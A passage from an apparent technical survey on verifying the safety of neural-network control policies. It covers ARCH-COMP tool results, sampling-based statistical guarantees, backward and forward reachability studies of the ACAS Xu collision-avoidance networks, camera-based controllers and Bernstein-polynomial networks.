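Akinwande, Katz and colleagues (2026), in *A New Strategy for Verifying Reach-Avoid Specifications in Neural Feedback Systems*, outlined the same division of the horizon before they had results. Two earlier papers also combine forward and backward analysis. FaBRIC cites a 2025 paper by Wang, Chen and others that uses both to shrink the domain for linear plants. Zhang, Zhang and Xu (2024), in *Reachability Analysis of Neural Network Control Systems with Tunable Accuracy and Efficiency*, compute sets in both directions using hybrid zonotopes.

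### Forward tools at ARCH-COMP

ARCH-COMP results show what forward analysis can do without backward steps. *ARCH-COMP26 Category Report* (Sasaki, Wooding and colleagues, 2026) describes results on 12 problems for four tools, CORA, CROWN-Reach, immrax and JuliaReach, all of which entered with forward methods. JuliaReach can also propagate sets backward through a network, but its entry computes forward sets. *ARCH-COMP25 Category Report* (Manzanas Lopez, Althoff and colleagues, 2025) included a fifth entrant, NNV, which also works forward.

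The table shows the 2026 proof times for some of the problems.

| Problem | State variables | CORA | CROWN-Reach | JuliaReach |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unicycle | 4 | 8 s | 11 s | 7 s |
| Attitude | 6 | 5 s | 3 s | 7 s |
| Double pendulum, less robust policy | 4 | not proved | 67 s | 825 s |
| Robot navigation, standard training | 4 | 412 s | 135 s | not proved |
| Robot navigation, robust training | 4 | 2 s | 22 s | 8 s |
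| Quadrotor | 12 | 33 s | 3,466 s | not proved |
| Spacecraft docking | 4 | not proved | – | not proved |

The quadrotor has twice as many state variables as Attitude and a horizon of 50 control steps. CORA proved in 33 seconds that the quadrotor reaches the right altitude and stays there. CROWN-Reach had to split the starting set into 1,024 pieces, and JuliaReach succeeded only with a starting set 100 times narrower in six of the variables. Docking has only four state variables but remains unsolved, which Sasaki and colleagues attribute to its nonlinear speed limit.

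The ARCH-COMP version of Unicycle has the same starting set and number of control steps (50) as Akinwande and colleagues' version, and its policy has 500 neurons, like their medium one. The competition tools needed 7 to 11 seconds, whereas FaBRIC needed about 260 seconds for each property and its forward baseline needed 1,158. The policies, goals and computers differ, so this is not a controlled comparison, but the gap is large enough to suggest that FaBRIC's speedup is over a slow kind of forward analysis. The baseline encodes the whole problem as mixed-integer programs, while tools such as CORA propagate sets through the plant and the network in turn.

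The Attitude results are much less comparable because the competition uses a horizon three times as long but a starting set with only a billionth of the volume.

### Small networks and known equations

None of the competition's policies has more than a thousand neurons or five hidden layers, and the largest takes 12 inputs. The policies that Akinwande and colleagues tested are in the same range. Neither set of tests includes a policy that reads camera images or any of the much larger networks that researchers can already verify in isolation.

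Every problem also comes with the plant's exact equations. The only disturbance in the Unicycle model is an error of at most 0.0001 in the acceleration, and the Attitude model has none. An engineer estimating the model from data would need a wider disturbance set, and these results don't show how quickly the proofs would fail as the set widens.

A policy's training can affect verification time as much as the choice of tool does. CORA took 412 seconds to verify the standard navigation policy but 2 seconds to verify one trained on whole sets of states. Akinwande and colleagues trained all nine policies themselves, so the tools could rank differently on other policies for the same plants.

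Modelling choices can reverse a result. In most of the competition's problems, the policy updates its output at fixed intervals, but immrax models it as responding continuously. Under that assumption, the single pendulum breaks its safety rule, although the other three tools proved it safe. Sasaki and colleagues list immrax's result for Attitude as a violation in their table but describe it as a successful proof in their text.

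In both comparisons, researchers tested their own tools. ARCH-COMP runs every entry on the same server and publishes the code, but entrants tune their settings to each problem. Two of FaBRIC's authors, Katz and Kochenderfer, also helped develop HyBReach-MILP, so careless use of that baseline is less likely.

The competition has kept the same 12 problems since 2024, so entrants have had time to adapt to them. Between 2025 and 2026, the returning tools became faster on some problems but solved essentially the same ones. Sasaki and colleagues suggest that larger networks, richer plants and harder specifications would now lead to more progress.

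## Statistical guarantees from sampled trajectories

Every tool in these benchmarks needs the plant's equations and a network small enough to bound, but a weaker kind of certificate needs only a simulator. The analyst claims that a region of states is safe, draws starting states from it at random, runs the closed loop from each for the whole horizon, and counts the runs that enter the unsafe set. The count gives an upper bound on the fraction of the region from which the policy fails. The policy can be any size and can take camera images as input, because the analyst only has to run it.

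### Counting clean runs

Let p be the true fraction of failing starts. The probability that N independent runs all stay safe is (1 − p)^N. If p were greater than ε, this probability would be below (1 − ε)^N. The analyst picks a small number β and makes N large enough that (1 − ε)^N ≤ β, which means

N ≥ ln(1/β) / ln(1/(1 − ε)).

To show with confidence 1 − 10⁻⁶ that at most 0.1% of starts fail, the analyst needs 13.8155/0.0010005, or 13,809, runs without a failure. This confidence means that a region where more than 0.1% of starts fail would pass the test with probability at most one in a million. Reducing that probability to 10⁻¹² only doubles the number of runs, but lowering the allowed failure rate to 0.01% takes ten times as many.

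The formula does not depend on the number of state variables or the number of steps. Error cannot build up from step to step as it does in a backward recursion, because each sample is a complete run that either enters the unsafe set or doesn't. The sampled bound Givens and colleagues give for ConDR lacks this advantage because it covers single states and times.

### Choosing the region from the samples

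The rule assumes that the analyst fixed the region before drawing the samples. Suppose the analyst instead draws 13,809 starting states from a large region, finds 500 failures and cuts a tiny hole around each. The remaining region contains no sampled failures, but it still contains nearly all the failing states.

Scenario optimisation prevents this by letting the analyst choose only a few numbers, which must satisfy a constraint for every sample. A theorem then bounds how often a new sample would violate that constraint. With a neural value function, the analyst needs only one number, a level δ. Each δ defines a candidate region containing the states whose learned value exceeds it, and the method sets δ to the highest learned value among the sampled failures.

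Let δ* be the level for which a random sample has probability exactly ε of being a failing state above that level. The method sets δ below δ* only if none of the N samples is such a state, which happens with probability (1 − ε)^N. The zero-failure rule still gives the right N because the regions are nested and the analyst chooses only one number, δ. Choosing d numbers requires more samples, and N ≥ (2/ε)(ln(1/β) + d) is always enough.

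This bound limits failures as a share of everything sampled. If the remaining region is a tenth of the original, failures could make up ten times as large a share of it. Lin and Bansal's 2022 method avoids this problem by drawing a new batch from only the current region after every change in the level δ. It simulates the policy that the value function implies, raises δ if any run fails, and otherwise stops, usually after three or four rounds. A bad region could pass in any round, but over M rounds the total risk is at most Mβ, which is negligible for their β of 10⁻¹⁶. They allowed 0.1% failures and used 75,683 runs per batch, about twice what the zero-failure rule requires.

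In tests on DeepReach networks, the correction removed 26% of the learned safe region for three cars that must not collide, a system with nine state variables. In a check with a million new starting states, the failure rate was five in a million. The rate was the same for a rocket landing problem with six state variables. *Reachability Barrier Networks* (2025) applies the same shift to learned barrier functions and notes that it leaves their slopes unchanged, so the corrected function steers the system in the same direction.

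A uniform shift shrinks the region more than necessary when the errors are concentrated in one place. In a deliberately undertrained network for a single car, most failures occurred near one heading, but the shift shrank the region at every heading. Lin and Bansal trained a second network to predict where the failures were, split the states into ten groups by its output, and corrected each group separately. This increased the certified volume by 35%.

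### Allowing some failures

A single outlier with a high learned value can also cost a large part of the region. Lin and Bansal (2023), in *Verification of Neural Reachable Tubes via Scenario Optimization and Conformal Prediction*, therefore accept k failures among N runs and find the smallest ε that satisfies

Σ C(N, i) εⁱ (1 − ε)^(N−i) ≤ β, summed from i = 0 to k.

C(N, i) is the number of ways to choose i runs from N, and the left-hand side is the probability of k or fewer failures if the true failure rate is ε. One failure among 13,809 runs raises the bound on that rate only from 0.1% to 0.12%. For the three cars, lowering the guaranteed safe share from 99.999% to 99.974% raised the certified part of the state space from 56% to 81%.

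The 2023 paper also derives this formula from conformal prediction, which uses the ranking of past scores to predict where a new score will fall. Here the score measures how close a run comes to the unsafe set. If the analyst decides beforehand to ignore the k worst of N scores, the fraction of future runs that score at least as well as the worst remaining score follows a Beta(N − k, k + 1) distribution.

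The proof, however, sets k to the number of failures observed. Dietrich, Krasowski and Arcak (2026) point out in *Probably Approximately Correct Guarantees for Data-Driven Reachability Analysis* that conformal prediction requires the error rate to be fixed in advance. They fix this by making the guarantee hold for every possible number of failures at once, which requires dividing β by N + 1. In a test with 1,500 runs, this raised the average bound from 2.3% to 2.8%.

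Despite the mistake, the formula is valid for a region fixed in advance and tested on fresh runs. In that case it is the standard binomial bound, which Dietrich and colleagues call the holdout method, and k can be a value observed in those runs. An analyst who tries many levels on the same runs and keeps the best should divide β by the number of levels, which loosens the bound only slightly when β is 10⁻¹⁶.

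Testing on fresh runs is often also the fastest way to correct for having chosen a region from data. *Data-Driven Reachability with Scenario Optimization and the Holdout Method* (Dietrich, Devonport and colleagues, 2025) estimates a forward reachable set for an oscillator from 3,000 simulations. Fitting the set to half of the simulations and testing it on the other half gave a bound of 1.8% in about 15 seconds. Fitting it to all 3,000 and correcting for the reuse of the same data gave a bound of 3.5% and took 22 minutes.

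### Larger systems

| Work | System | State variables | Failures allowed | Certified share of states |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lin and Bansal, 2023 | Three cars | 9 | 0.01% | 80% |
| Lin and Bansal, 2023 | Rocket landing | 6 | 0.01% | 37% |
| Lin and Bansal, 2023 | Rocket with no-go zones | 6 | 0.01% | 19% |
| Feng and colleagues, 2025 | Quadrotor | 13 | 0.1% | 94% |
| Feng and colleagues, 2025 | Model racing car | 7 | 0.1% | 76% |
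| *Unified Overview of Safety Certificate Functions*, 2026 | Model racing car | 7 | 1% | 21–51% |

The shares of states certified are not comparable between papers because they depend on which states each paper includes. The quadrotor's obstacle, for example, takes up only 3% of its state space. Within a paper, however, the shares measure progress. Lin and Bansal could certify no states in the rocket problem with no-go zones until they retrained the network on simulated outcomes, and Feng and colleagues could certify none of the racing car's states with plain DeepReach.

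The 2026 results come from a million runs per network. Some of those networks receive 66 observations, including simulated laser range readings, instead of the seven state variables. A larger certified share did not mean better driving, since the networks with shares of 25–27% got the car further around the track than the one with 51%.

Smith, Deglurkar and colleagues (2026), in *From Global to Local*, run such a test during flight. Their drone races an opponent, a problem with 12 state variables in all, and checking the states around the drone takes 47 milliseconds on average. To finish in time, they use batches of 158 runs and allow a failure rate of 10%. By the zero-failure rule, 158 runs without a failure would support a bound of 4.3% at the same confidence.

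The second certificate, computed before the race, is less well supported. It bounds how far two nearby runs drift apart at each time step, and each bound may fail for 10% of pairs. The proof treats these bounds separately, although they must all hold at once. For a joint guarantee over 30 steps, the scenario formula would require about 740 pairs instead of 158.

*Statistically Assuring Safety of Control Systems using Ensembles of Safety Filters* (Tabbara, 2025) uses conformal prediction to decide when a filter should take over from an unsafe controller. The guarantee then covers the filter and controller together.

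### Rarely and never

Without disturbances, each starting state either always fails or never does, so a failure rate of 0.1% means certain failure from 0.1% of the region. The doubling example has plant 2x + u and policy −max(x, 0). With the starting set [−0.25001, 1] and a horizon of four steps, every start from −0.25001 to −0.25 reaches the unsafe set [−8, −4] at step four. These starts make up about eight millionths of the starting set, so 13,809 runs from random starts have about a nine in ten chance of missing them all. The resulting certificate is true, but a robot that always starts at −0.250005 always crashes. The exact backward set includes these starts, however narrow their interval.

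Such a pocket can be wide in higher dimensions. With nine state variables, a cube that holds 0.1% of the volume can span 46% of the range of every variable. The runs can therefore miss a wider pocket as the dimension grows, even though the number of runs stays the same.

Dietrich and colleagues show how many samples it would take to establish that failures never happen, rather than that they are rare. Suppose the starting states form a ball of radius 1 in d dimensions, and how deep a run goes into the unsafe set changes by at most L per unit of distance between starting states. If the starting states that lead to failure fill a fraction ε of the ball, a run from one of them can reach a depth of L ε^(1/d). Guaranteeing that no run goes deeper than γ therefore takes about (L/γ)^d samples, which is a billion when γ is L/10 and d is 9.

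The bound is also an average over the distribution the analyst sampled from, which is usually uniform. If a robot always starts in a corner that makes up 1% of the region, up to 10% of its starts could fail. An adversary who knows which states fail can start the system there every time. Smith and colleagues state that their bounds hold for the sampling distributions, not for the states the drone reaches in flight. For the same reason, two one-second guarantees can't be combined into a two-second guarantee, because the states at the end of the first second follow a different distribution from the one sampled.

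Feng and colleagues certify only one second of driving. They also report 30 filtered runs of 25 seconds without a collision, but those runs alone show only that the failure rate is below 10%, with 95% confidence.

Sampling can also miss rare sequences of disturbances. *Safe and Robust Neural Policy Learning with Statistical Verification for Sim-to-Real Deployment* (2026) draws a sequence of disturbances along with each starting state, so its guarantee covers disturbances as they usually occur. Suppose a crash requires a gust from the left at each of 20 steps, and the simulator chooses left or right at random with equal probability at each step. About one run in a million crashes, so a sample of 13,809 runs will almost certainly contain no crash. A backward analysis with bounded disturbances still counts the starting state as unsafe. Lin and Bansal left worst-case disturbances to future work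 in both papers, and Feng and colleagues do not model disturbances.

More runs do not help if the simulator is wrong. In the doubling example, simulated runs from 0.5 would never reveal the crash that an unmodelled drift causes. Sound methods can allow for a bounded model error by treating it as a disturbance. *Conformal Reachability for Safe Control in Unknown Environments* (2026) attempts something similar with data, though its guarantee is still statistical. It trains a network to predict the plant's motion, uses conformal prediction to estimate the size of the network's prediction errors, and includes those errors in its reachability analysis.

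### When there is no proof to be had

One argument for sampling is that sound methods often return no answer for systems of this size. Grid methods work only up to about six state variables, and the solver that checked a neural value function everywhere could handle only 16 neurons. *Formal Safety Verification and Refinement for Generative Motion Planners* (2025) reports that the sound over-approximation for a planner with three hidden layers of 256 neurons grew without limit, even though the simulated trajectories stayed bounded. *Training with Hard Constraints* (2026) therefore recommends sampling for high-dimensional systems, although this leaves a small chance of violation.

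The case for statistical tests is strongest for large regions. CORA's forward proof for the 12-variable quadrotor covers one starting set and one manoeuvre, while the statistical tests cover much of the state space. If the dangerous starting states are known or an opponent can choose them, the proof is more useful despite its narrower coverage.

A compromise between sampled guarantees and conventional over-approximations is hard to find. Dietrich and colleagues point out that making a sampled guarantee certain rather than probabilistic requires extra information, such as a limit on how quickly nearby trajectories separate. That information is often enough to compute a conventional over-approximation without random sampling.

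## Case studies of aircraft and robots

One of the most widely studied learned policies in this field is for aircraft collision avoidance. The Airborne Collision Avoidance System X (ACAS X) gives advice on avoiding another aircraft in roughly the last minute before a possible collision. The studies below concern the turn advice from ACAS Xu, the version for unmanned aircraft.

### Score tables and the networks that compress them

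*Aircraft Collision Avoidance Systems* (Katz, Moss and colleagues, 2025) explains how engineers compute the table that ACAS X uses to choose advisories. Engineers divide the possible encounters into a finite grid of states and score every available advisory in each state. The computation starts at the moment of collision and works back one time step at a time, as backward reachability does, but it averages over the ways the aircraft might move instead of assuming the worst case. A collision carries a large penalty and an alert a small one, so the system doesn't issue an alert when the risk is low. In flight, it looks up the current state and picks the advisory with the best score.

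*On the Applicability of Safety Nets* (Christensen, Stefani and colleagues, 2026) reports that the full ACAS Xu table takes hundreds of gigabytes, while a current flight computer may have 512 megabytes of memory. Researchers therefore trained 45 ReLU networks to reproduce the scores of an early ACAS Xu prototype in about a thousandth of the space. The system chooses a network based on the previous advisory and the time left until the aircraft lose vertical separation. The five advisories are "clear of conflict", a weak left or right turn at 1.5° per second, and a strong left or right turn at 3° per second.

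Most verification work checks single decisions by these networks, as Vincent and Schwager did with polyhedral marching. The ACAS Xu benchmark in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (2026) still consists of ten properties, each about a single decision. Julian and Kochenderfer call such properties sanity checks in *Guaranteeing Safety for Neural Network-Based Aircraft Collision Avoidance Systems* (2019), because a network can satisfy them all and still let two aircraft collide over a series of decisions.

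### Backward from the collision

Bak and Tran (2022), in *Neural Network Compression of ACAS Xu Early Prototype is Unsafe*, analysed the whole closed loop. Their assumptions favour the system: the intruder flies straight at constant speed, the sensors make no errors, and the ownship (the aircraft that carries the system) follows every advisory exactly and at once. An encounter begins with the aircraft more than 60,760 feet (about 10 nautical miles) apart. It is unsafe if they come within 500 feet horizontally with no vertical separation.

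Bak and Tran add a step that rounds the state before it enters the network. The coarsest setting groups positions into cells 500 feet wide, speeds into bands of 100 feet per second and headings into bands of 1.5°. Every state in a cell produces the same advisory, which can be found by running the network once.

The search starts by dividing the collision states into 1,267,200 pieces, one for each combination of 4 position cells, 11 ownship speeds, 12 intruder speeds, 240 headings, 5 advisories that the ownship might have been following, and 2 cases for whether the aircraft were already level with each other. Within each piece, the advisory and therefore the turn rate are known. The motion over one second is then linear and invertible, so a matrix multiplication gives the exact states one second earlier.

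Some of the earlier states in the set would have produced a different advisory, so the algorithm lists the cells that overlap the set, runs the networks on each one, and keeps only the cells that produce the assumed advisory. It then repeats the step from the remaining cells. A branch ends when it has no predecessors left or when it reaches a state beyond 60,760 feet, in which case that state is the start of an unsafe encounter.

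The algorithm avoids running the network in reverse. It assumes an output for the network, steps the plant backward in time under that output, and uses the network only to check the assumption. This works because the network has only five possible outputs, whereas a policy with a continuous steering command would have infinitely many to try.

The search usually found an unsafe encounter in less than a minute. Bak and Tran replayed these encounters with the original networks, without rounding, and the aircraft still collided. In one, a slow ownship turns as soon as a fast intruder comes into range but cannot get clear in time. A longer detection range might fix that. In a more worrying one, the ownship is already leaving the intruder's path when the system turns it back into danger. In a third, the advisory switches from weak left to strong right seconds before the collision, just as the angle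 to the intruder wraps from −π to π. The ground robot certified by mixed-integer programs had a similar fault. Bak and Tran did not run the original score table on these encounters, so it is unclear how many of the failures come from the compression.

Random simulation also finds such failures, but only some kinds. With the aircraft at the same altitude, batches of 1.5 million random encounters produced 17 collisions on average, or about one in 88,000 encounters. A sampling test with 13,809 runs would therefore have about an 85% chance of producing none. Across 100 batches, no collision involved an ownship faster than 452 feet per second, whereas the backward search found one at 882 feet per second. When the aircraft were still closing in altitude, 150 million simulations produced only about seven collisions.

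### What rounding changes

Bak and Tran also proved safety for a narrower range of conditions. With ownship speeds of 1,000 to 1,200 feet per second and smaller cells, the search covered 3.7 million pieces in 32 minutes and found no unsafe encounter. At 950 to 1,000 feet per second, it found an unsafe encounter that also occurs with the original networks.

The proof applies to the system with rounding. The original network may give different advice elsewhere in a cell than at the cell's representative point, so it could still fail at speeds where the rounded system is safe. To rely on the proof, an engineer has to build the rounding into the aircraft's software, which Bak and Tran expect to reduce performance slightly. The method works for networks of any size or type because it only has to run them. The number of cells limits the method, so Bak and Tran reduce it by placing the intruder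 at the origin and pointing it east, which leaves five rounded variables.

The analysis also checks for collisions only once a second. Two aircraft that meet head-on at 1,200 feet per second each close 2,400 feet between checks, so they can cross the 1,000-foot-wide unsafe circle undetected. It does cover the same encounter starting a fraction of a second later, which would often expose the collision, but the advisories might differ. Bak and Tran suggest enlarging the sets to cover the time between checks.

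### Forward from the edge of sensor range

Julian and Kochenderfer had already verified a simpler system, HorizontalCAS, with forward reachability analysis. HorizontalCAS is an open-source imitation of an early version of ACAS Xu. It has 40 networks, each with 125 hidden neurons, and fixes the speeds at 200 feet per second for the ownship and 185 for the intruder.

The analysis divided the state space into 74.1 million cells and used a network verifier, ReluVal, to find every advisory that could occur in each one. Starting 80 seconds before the aircraft lose vertical separation, it marked every cell the encounter could reach in the next second, and repeated this until the set of marked cells stopped changing. The set never touched the collision region, so the proof has no time limit. The proof covers the networks as trained, without rounding, but holds only under narrow conditions.

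| Condition | Result |
|---|---|
| Both aircraft keep exactly to the modelled turn rates | safe, at least 1,046 feet apart |
| Turn rates vary slightly | not proved |
| Turn rates vary by 0.2° per second, networks retrained to alert more often | safe |
| Position error of 5% of the distance | not proved |
| Equal speeds | not proved |

The failed proofs do not show that the system is unsafe, since the cells over-approximate its motion. With equal speeds, for example, the approximation lets the intruder move gradually closer than it really could. *Generating Probabilistic Safety Guarantees for Neural Network Controllers* (2021) objects that worst-case analysis can also reject a system because of manoeuvres that aircraft are very unlikely to fly, and estimates probabilities instead.

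VerticalCAS, a companion system that orders climbs and descents, failed verification when Julian and Kochenderfer allowed pilots three seconds to respond. The network kept reversing its orders while the pilot was still obeying an old one. The proof succeeded again after a rule against second reversals was added.

Bak and Tran ran their method at HorizontalCAS's two speeds, on the larger ACAS Xu networks, and obtained a proof in 61 seconds. Julian and Kochenderfer needed 227 processor-hours. Bak and Tran's server had 128 virtual processors, so their run may have used about two processor-hours, roughly a hundredth as much. This difference is weak evidence for working backward, because all 227 hours were spent on verifier queries that rounding makes unnecessary, and a forward search with rounded states would also have avoided them.

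### A controller that steers by camera

A policy that receives camera images is harder to analyse than the collision-avoidance networks, which receive distances and angles, because no formula relates the aircraft's state to the image. In *Discovering Closed-Loop Failures of Vision-Based Controllers via Reachability Analysis*, Chakraborty and Bansal (2022) use a simulator to relate the two. Their main example is the taxiing aircraft that Lin and colleagues later analysed with bounds on the estimation error.

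A grid of about a million points covered the aircraft's distance from the centreline, position along the runway and heading. At each point, the flight simulator X-Plane rendered the view from the wing camera, and the network's estimates from that image determined the steering command. In a fixed scene, the image depends only on the state, so the commands are samples of an ordinary policy u = π(x), which is all that a Hamilton-Jacobi solver needs. The analysis took about 6.5 hours, most of it spent rendering images and running the network.

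Chakraborty and Bansal isolated the failures caused by vision by comparing this tube with a second one, computed for an aircraft with perfect estimates. The camera-based tube was larger near the edges of the runway, where an aircraft pointing outward has little of the tarmac in view. It was also lopsided, because the camera is on the right wing and captures less of the runway from the right-hand side.

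One large bulge in the tube arose because, from some starting states in the morning, the network mistook a side marking for the centreline and steered the aircraft off the runway. When Chakraborty and Bansal covered the marking with a patch of runway colour, the aircraft stayed on the runway. It also stayed on at night, when the marking was too dark to see. Further along the runway, however, the aircraft ran off near the left edge at night because the network could not make out the centreline.

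Random simulation took 145 runs on average to find the marking failure once. At six seconds a run, that is about 15 minutes, so testing could have found it as well. The tube's advantage is that it shows how far the failure extends. Chakraborty and Bansal estimate that simulating a run from every grid point would take 67.5 days, but this assumes that each run needs new images. Forward simulations that reused the stored commands would also take little compute.

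Their second example is a wheeled robot indoors, with five state variables and a policy built on ResNet-50, a standard 50-layer image network. The analysis took 6.5 days. The robot tried to drive through gaps that were too narrow, drove at a glass door, and steered into a particular wall until the researchers changed the wall's colour. The method can handle a network far larger than any in the ARCH-COMP problems because it never has to bound the network's output.

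The taxiing tube applies only to the scene rendered in X-Plane, which shows one runway at a particular hour. A wet surface or a new marking would change the images and therefore the policy's actions. The solver also has no information about views between grid points, which are 1.5 metres apart along the runway. Chakraborty and Bansal therefore call the tube approximate and use it to find failures, which they then confirm by simulation. *Enhancing Safety and Robustness of Vision-Based Controllers via Reachability Analysis* (2024) uses failures found this way to trigger a backup controller or to refine the policy.

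Lin and colleagues use error bounds that do not depend on a scene, so their analysis applies as long as the errors stay within those bounds. But the original controller failed when they widened the bounds only slightly, to cover 99.7% of the test errors. They used the tubes to choose different steering gains that were safe with the wider bounds.

### Several learned policies at once

Two moving robots could collide anywhere, so the unsafe set has no fixed location, and the states that lead to a collision would cover the whole map. *Collision Avoidance Verification of Multiagent Systems with Learned Policies* (Dong, Omidshafiei and Everett, 2024) uses the position of one robot relative to the other. The unsafe set is then a square around the origin, wherever the robots are.

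A mixed-integer program finds each side of a polygon that encloses the relative positions from which the two policies can cause a collision one step later. The program encodes both ReLU networks exactly and allows for bounded errors in the positions they receive. If the polygon lies inside the unsafe square, the robots can never collide unless they start in a collision. The method is conservative in a new way, because the polygon includes any relative position that is dangerous somewhere in the arena, even if it is harmless almost everywhere else.

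Dong and colleagues trained two robots to imitate a standard collision-avoidance algorithm. The networks matched it closely, but the polygon extended beyond the square, so the analysis did not verify the pair as safe. In two million simulations, some of the positions outside the square did lead to collisions. The polygon, which took 11 seconds to compute, can still be used to warn of collisions during operation. Given rough positions for both robots, a small linear program checks in 1.4 milliseconds whether a collision is possible at the next step. Dong and colleagues also computed polygons for up to five steps back, using each one as the target for the next.

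With more than two robots, the analysis covers each pair separately. This is enough here because every collision involves two robots and the policies are fixed. Ten robots make 45 pairs, and each pair took about 320 seconds on average to analyse. Analysing them one after another would take about four hours, but they can be analysed in parallel. The robots in this test had not learned to avoid one another, so the test measures computing time, not safety.

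### Flight tests and regulators

All of these studies used simulated vehicles. The flight tests of ACAS X show what trials on real aircraft can add, although they tested the score table and involved no reachability certificate. Engineers flew 279 scripted encounters during the development of ACAS Xa, the version for large passenger aircraft. Katz and colleagues report that these encounters exposed several performance problems and helped validate the simulation models. Nine months of ordinary flights then led to further changes in the alerts and tracking software.

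The second kind of result matters most for a reachability certificate, because the proof depends on the model. A trial in which a safety filter prevents every crash mainly tests the filter. Even 279 runs from random starts without a failure would show only that the failure rate is below about 1.1%, with 95% confidence. To test the certificate as well, the engineers would have to record whether the vehicle, its sensors and the wind stayed within the bounds the proof assumes.

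Regulators do not appear to have accepted a backward reachability certificate for a learned policy. They accepted ACAS Xa based on published standards, large-scale simulation and flight tests. Katz and colleagues expect neural networks to require new regulatory processes, and Christensen and colleagues describe the guidance from the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) and the US Federal Aviation Administration as initial. EASA's *IPC Project ForMuLA*, a study with the manufacturer Collins Aerospace, concludes that formal methods can help meet some certification objectives but recommends no particular method or tool.

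The usual measure of safety also differs from what a certificate proves. Regulators compare the average risk of a near collision with and without the system. By this measure, TCAS, the predecessor of ACAS X, cuts the risk of a mid-air collision about eightfold when one of the two aircraft carries it. A system that does well on average may still fail in some encounters, like the one in which ACAS Xu's networks turned an aircraft back into danger, and a single such encounter is enough to make a backward proof fail.

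Christensen and colleagues propose a route to approval that avoids reachability analysis. Their "Safety Net" runs the network at every point of the score table's grid and stores a correction wherever the network and table disagree. For a simplified horizontal system, the network matched the table at 99.65% of points, and the network and corrections together took up less than 5 megabytes. Christensen and colleagues argue that this satisfies several EASA objectives by construction, because the corrected network matches the table at every grid point. Matching the table does not show that following it avoids collisions. Bak and Tran's backward search could check that for a version that rounds its inputs to the grid, since the search needs only the advisory in each cell.

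## Attempts beyond low-dimensional robotics

Backward reachability analysis requires a model of the system's dynamics, an unsafe set defined in terms of the system's state, and a state with few enough dimensions to compute with. Aircraft and small robots usually meet all three requirements, but a kitchen robot that must not spill or a chatbot that must not insult anyone does not, so researchers have had to learn or approximate whatever was missing.

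### Systems that come with equations

Hamilton-Jacobi theory is not specific to vehicles, and a survey by Ganai and colleagues lists work in several other fields that uses the same kind of equation. One group uses it to steer the reactions by which yeast breaks down sugar, another to manage the energy of a small power grid with data from Chile, and a third to model the magnetic field in a tokamak, a doughnut-shaped fusion device. These fields already have equations for the systems they control or model. But as the survey describes them, the studies look for a good control or describe the physics, and none checks whether an already trained policy is safe.

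Alavi and colleagues proved safety for a traffic model with 1,000 state variables. They used a barrier certificate instead of backward reachable sets, and the proof was possible only because the model is monotone.

### Changing the network to suit the proof

In *BernBRS*, Ibrahim Albool and Yasser Shoukry keep the proof and try to raise the limit on size. Their networks replace the ReLU with a polynomial that each neuron learns for itself:

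q(z) = c₀B₀(z) + c₁B₁(z) + … + cₙBₙ(z).

The Bᵢ are Bernstein polynomials on the interval of inputs that the neuron can receive. They are never negative and add up to one, so q(z) is a weighted average of the coefficients and lies between the smallest and the largest.

Suppose the interval is [0, 1] and the coefficients are 0, 1 and 0, so q(z) = 2z(1 − z). The coefficients bound q between 0 and 1, but its maximum is 0.5. A short averaging rule converts the coefficients into 0, 0.5 and 0.5 for the left half of the interval and 0.5, 0.5 and 0 for the right half, which makes the upper bound exact.

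The algorithm encloses each activation between two parallel lines, whose positions also come from the coefficients. The gap between the lines shrinks with the square of the interval's width, so halving the width divides the gap by about four. For a ReLU neuron whose range straddles zero, halving both ends of the range only halves CROWN's gap.

These forward bounds alternate with a backward pass that removes values incompatible with the target. Suppose a layer computes 2p + q, where p and q lie between 0 and 1, and the target requires the result to be at most 0.5. Since q is at least 0, p can be at most 0.25. If p is the output of an increasing activation such as z² on [0, 1], then z can be at most 0.5. The algorithm finds such limits by repeatedly halving an interval and keeping the outer end of the last one, so a limit may be slightly too loose but never too tight. The backward pass works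 even if the network has no inverse, because it only shrinks the finite intervals from the forward pass.

When the bounds leave a region undecided, the algorithm splits it. Because the upper and lower bounds on the output are parallel, the gap between them is exactly a sum with one term per neuron. Each term is the width of that neuron's enclosure times the output's sensitivity to the neuron. The algorithm estimates how much each possible split would reduce this sum and chooses the one with the largest reduction. It can also restrict many neurons at once, each to the narrow range where nearly all of its sampled values fall. Restricting p neurons this way creates at most 2p + 1 new regions, whereas splitting each neuron's range into three independently would create 3ᵖ.

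Each run returns both an under-approximation and an over-approximation, but the engineer must either train a Bernstein network from the start or train one to imitate the network already in use.

### One second of a simulated runner

The only multi-step test uses HalfCheetah, a running robot with 17 state variables and six motors, simulated in MuJoCo. The policy has one hidden layer of 128 Bernstein neurons. Albool and Shoukry ran the policy 50 times. The robot fell in eight runs, and they analysed five of these. For each fall, the unsafe set is a forward pitch of at least 1 radian at a fixed step just after the robot tips over. The analysis works backward from that set for up to 20 steps of 0.05 seconds each.

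MuJoCo's equations are too complicated for the method, so they replaced each simulator step with a linear approximation along the path of the recorded fall. They then chained the copies of policy and plant into one network, which has 40 layers and 3,360 neurons for the full 20 steps. A neuron with evenly spaced coefficients passes its input on unchanged, so carrying the state from step to step adds no relaxation error. The computation also uses no intermediate boxes, so it is fully symbolic.

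The 200 runs covered five falls, with two boxes of starting states at each of 20 horizons per fall, and took 12.4 GPU hours in total. The baseline was Rober and colleagues' method of splitting the input region, adapted to Bernstein networks. Albool and Shoukry compared the share of starting states that each method could certify to fall. The baseline never certified a larger share than the new algorithm on the 185 boxes they checked, even when it ran past its time limit.

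Joint splitting contributed little to this, since 99.6% of all splits were ordinary cuts along a state variable. According to Albool and Shoukry's analysis, a first-layer neuron can qualify for joint splitting only if the network has more than 21 inputs, and the HalfCheetah network has 17.

This analysis handles 17 state variables over 20 steps, whereas the quadrotor analysis handled six and stopped after one step. However, the proof covers only states close to a fall that had already happened. Even the larger box extends just 0.16 radians (about 9°) either side of the recorded pitch and 1.6 metres per second either side of the recorded speed. Each set also refers to a single step, so a start certified as outside the set could still tip the robot past 1 radian a step later.

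The linear plant model is the larger problem. In some runs its states reach a million, a value no robot's joints could reach. The linear approximation ignores the moments when a foot strikes or leaves the ground, and Albool and Shoukry warn that these contacts may make the model diverge from MuJoCo over longer horizons. To check the model, they used MuJoCo to replay starting states certified to lead to a fall, but this replay is not part of the proof. Treating the approximation error as a disturbance would account for it in the proof, but abrupt contacts make a small bound on the error unlikely.

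### Images and words in a single pass

The largest networks in the same paper have 2.3 million parameters, but they are image classifiers with no plant or time steps. For these networks, the backward set contains the slightly altered versions of a test image for which the correct label's score leads by more than a chosen margin. Albool and Shoukry set the margin so that about half of all altered images qualify.

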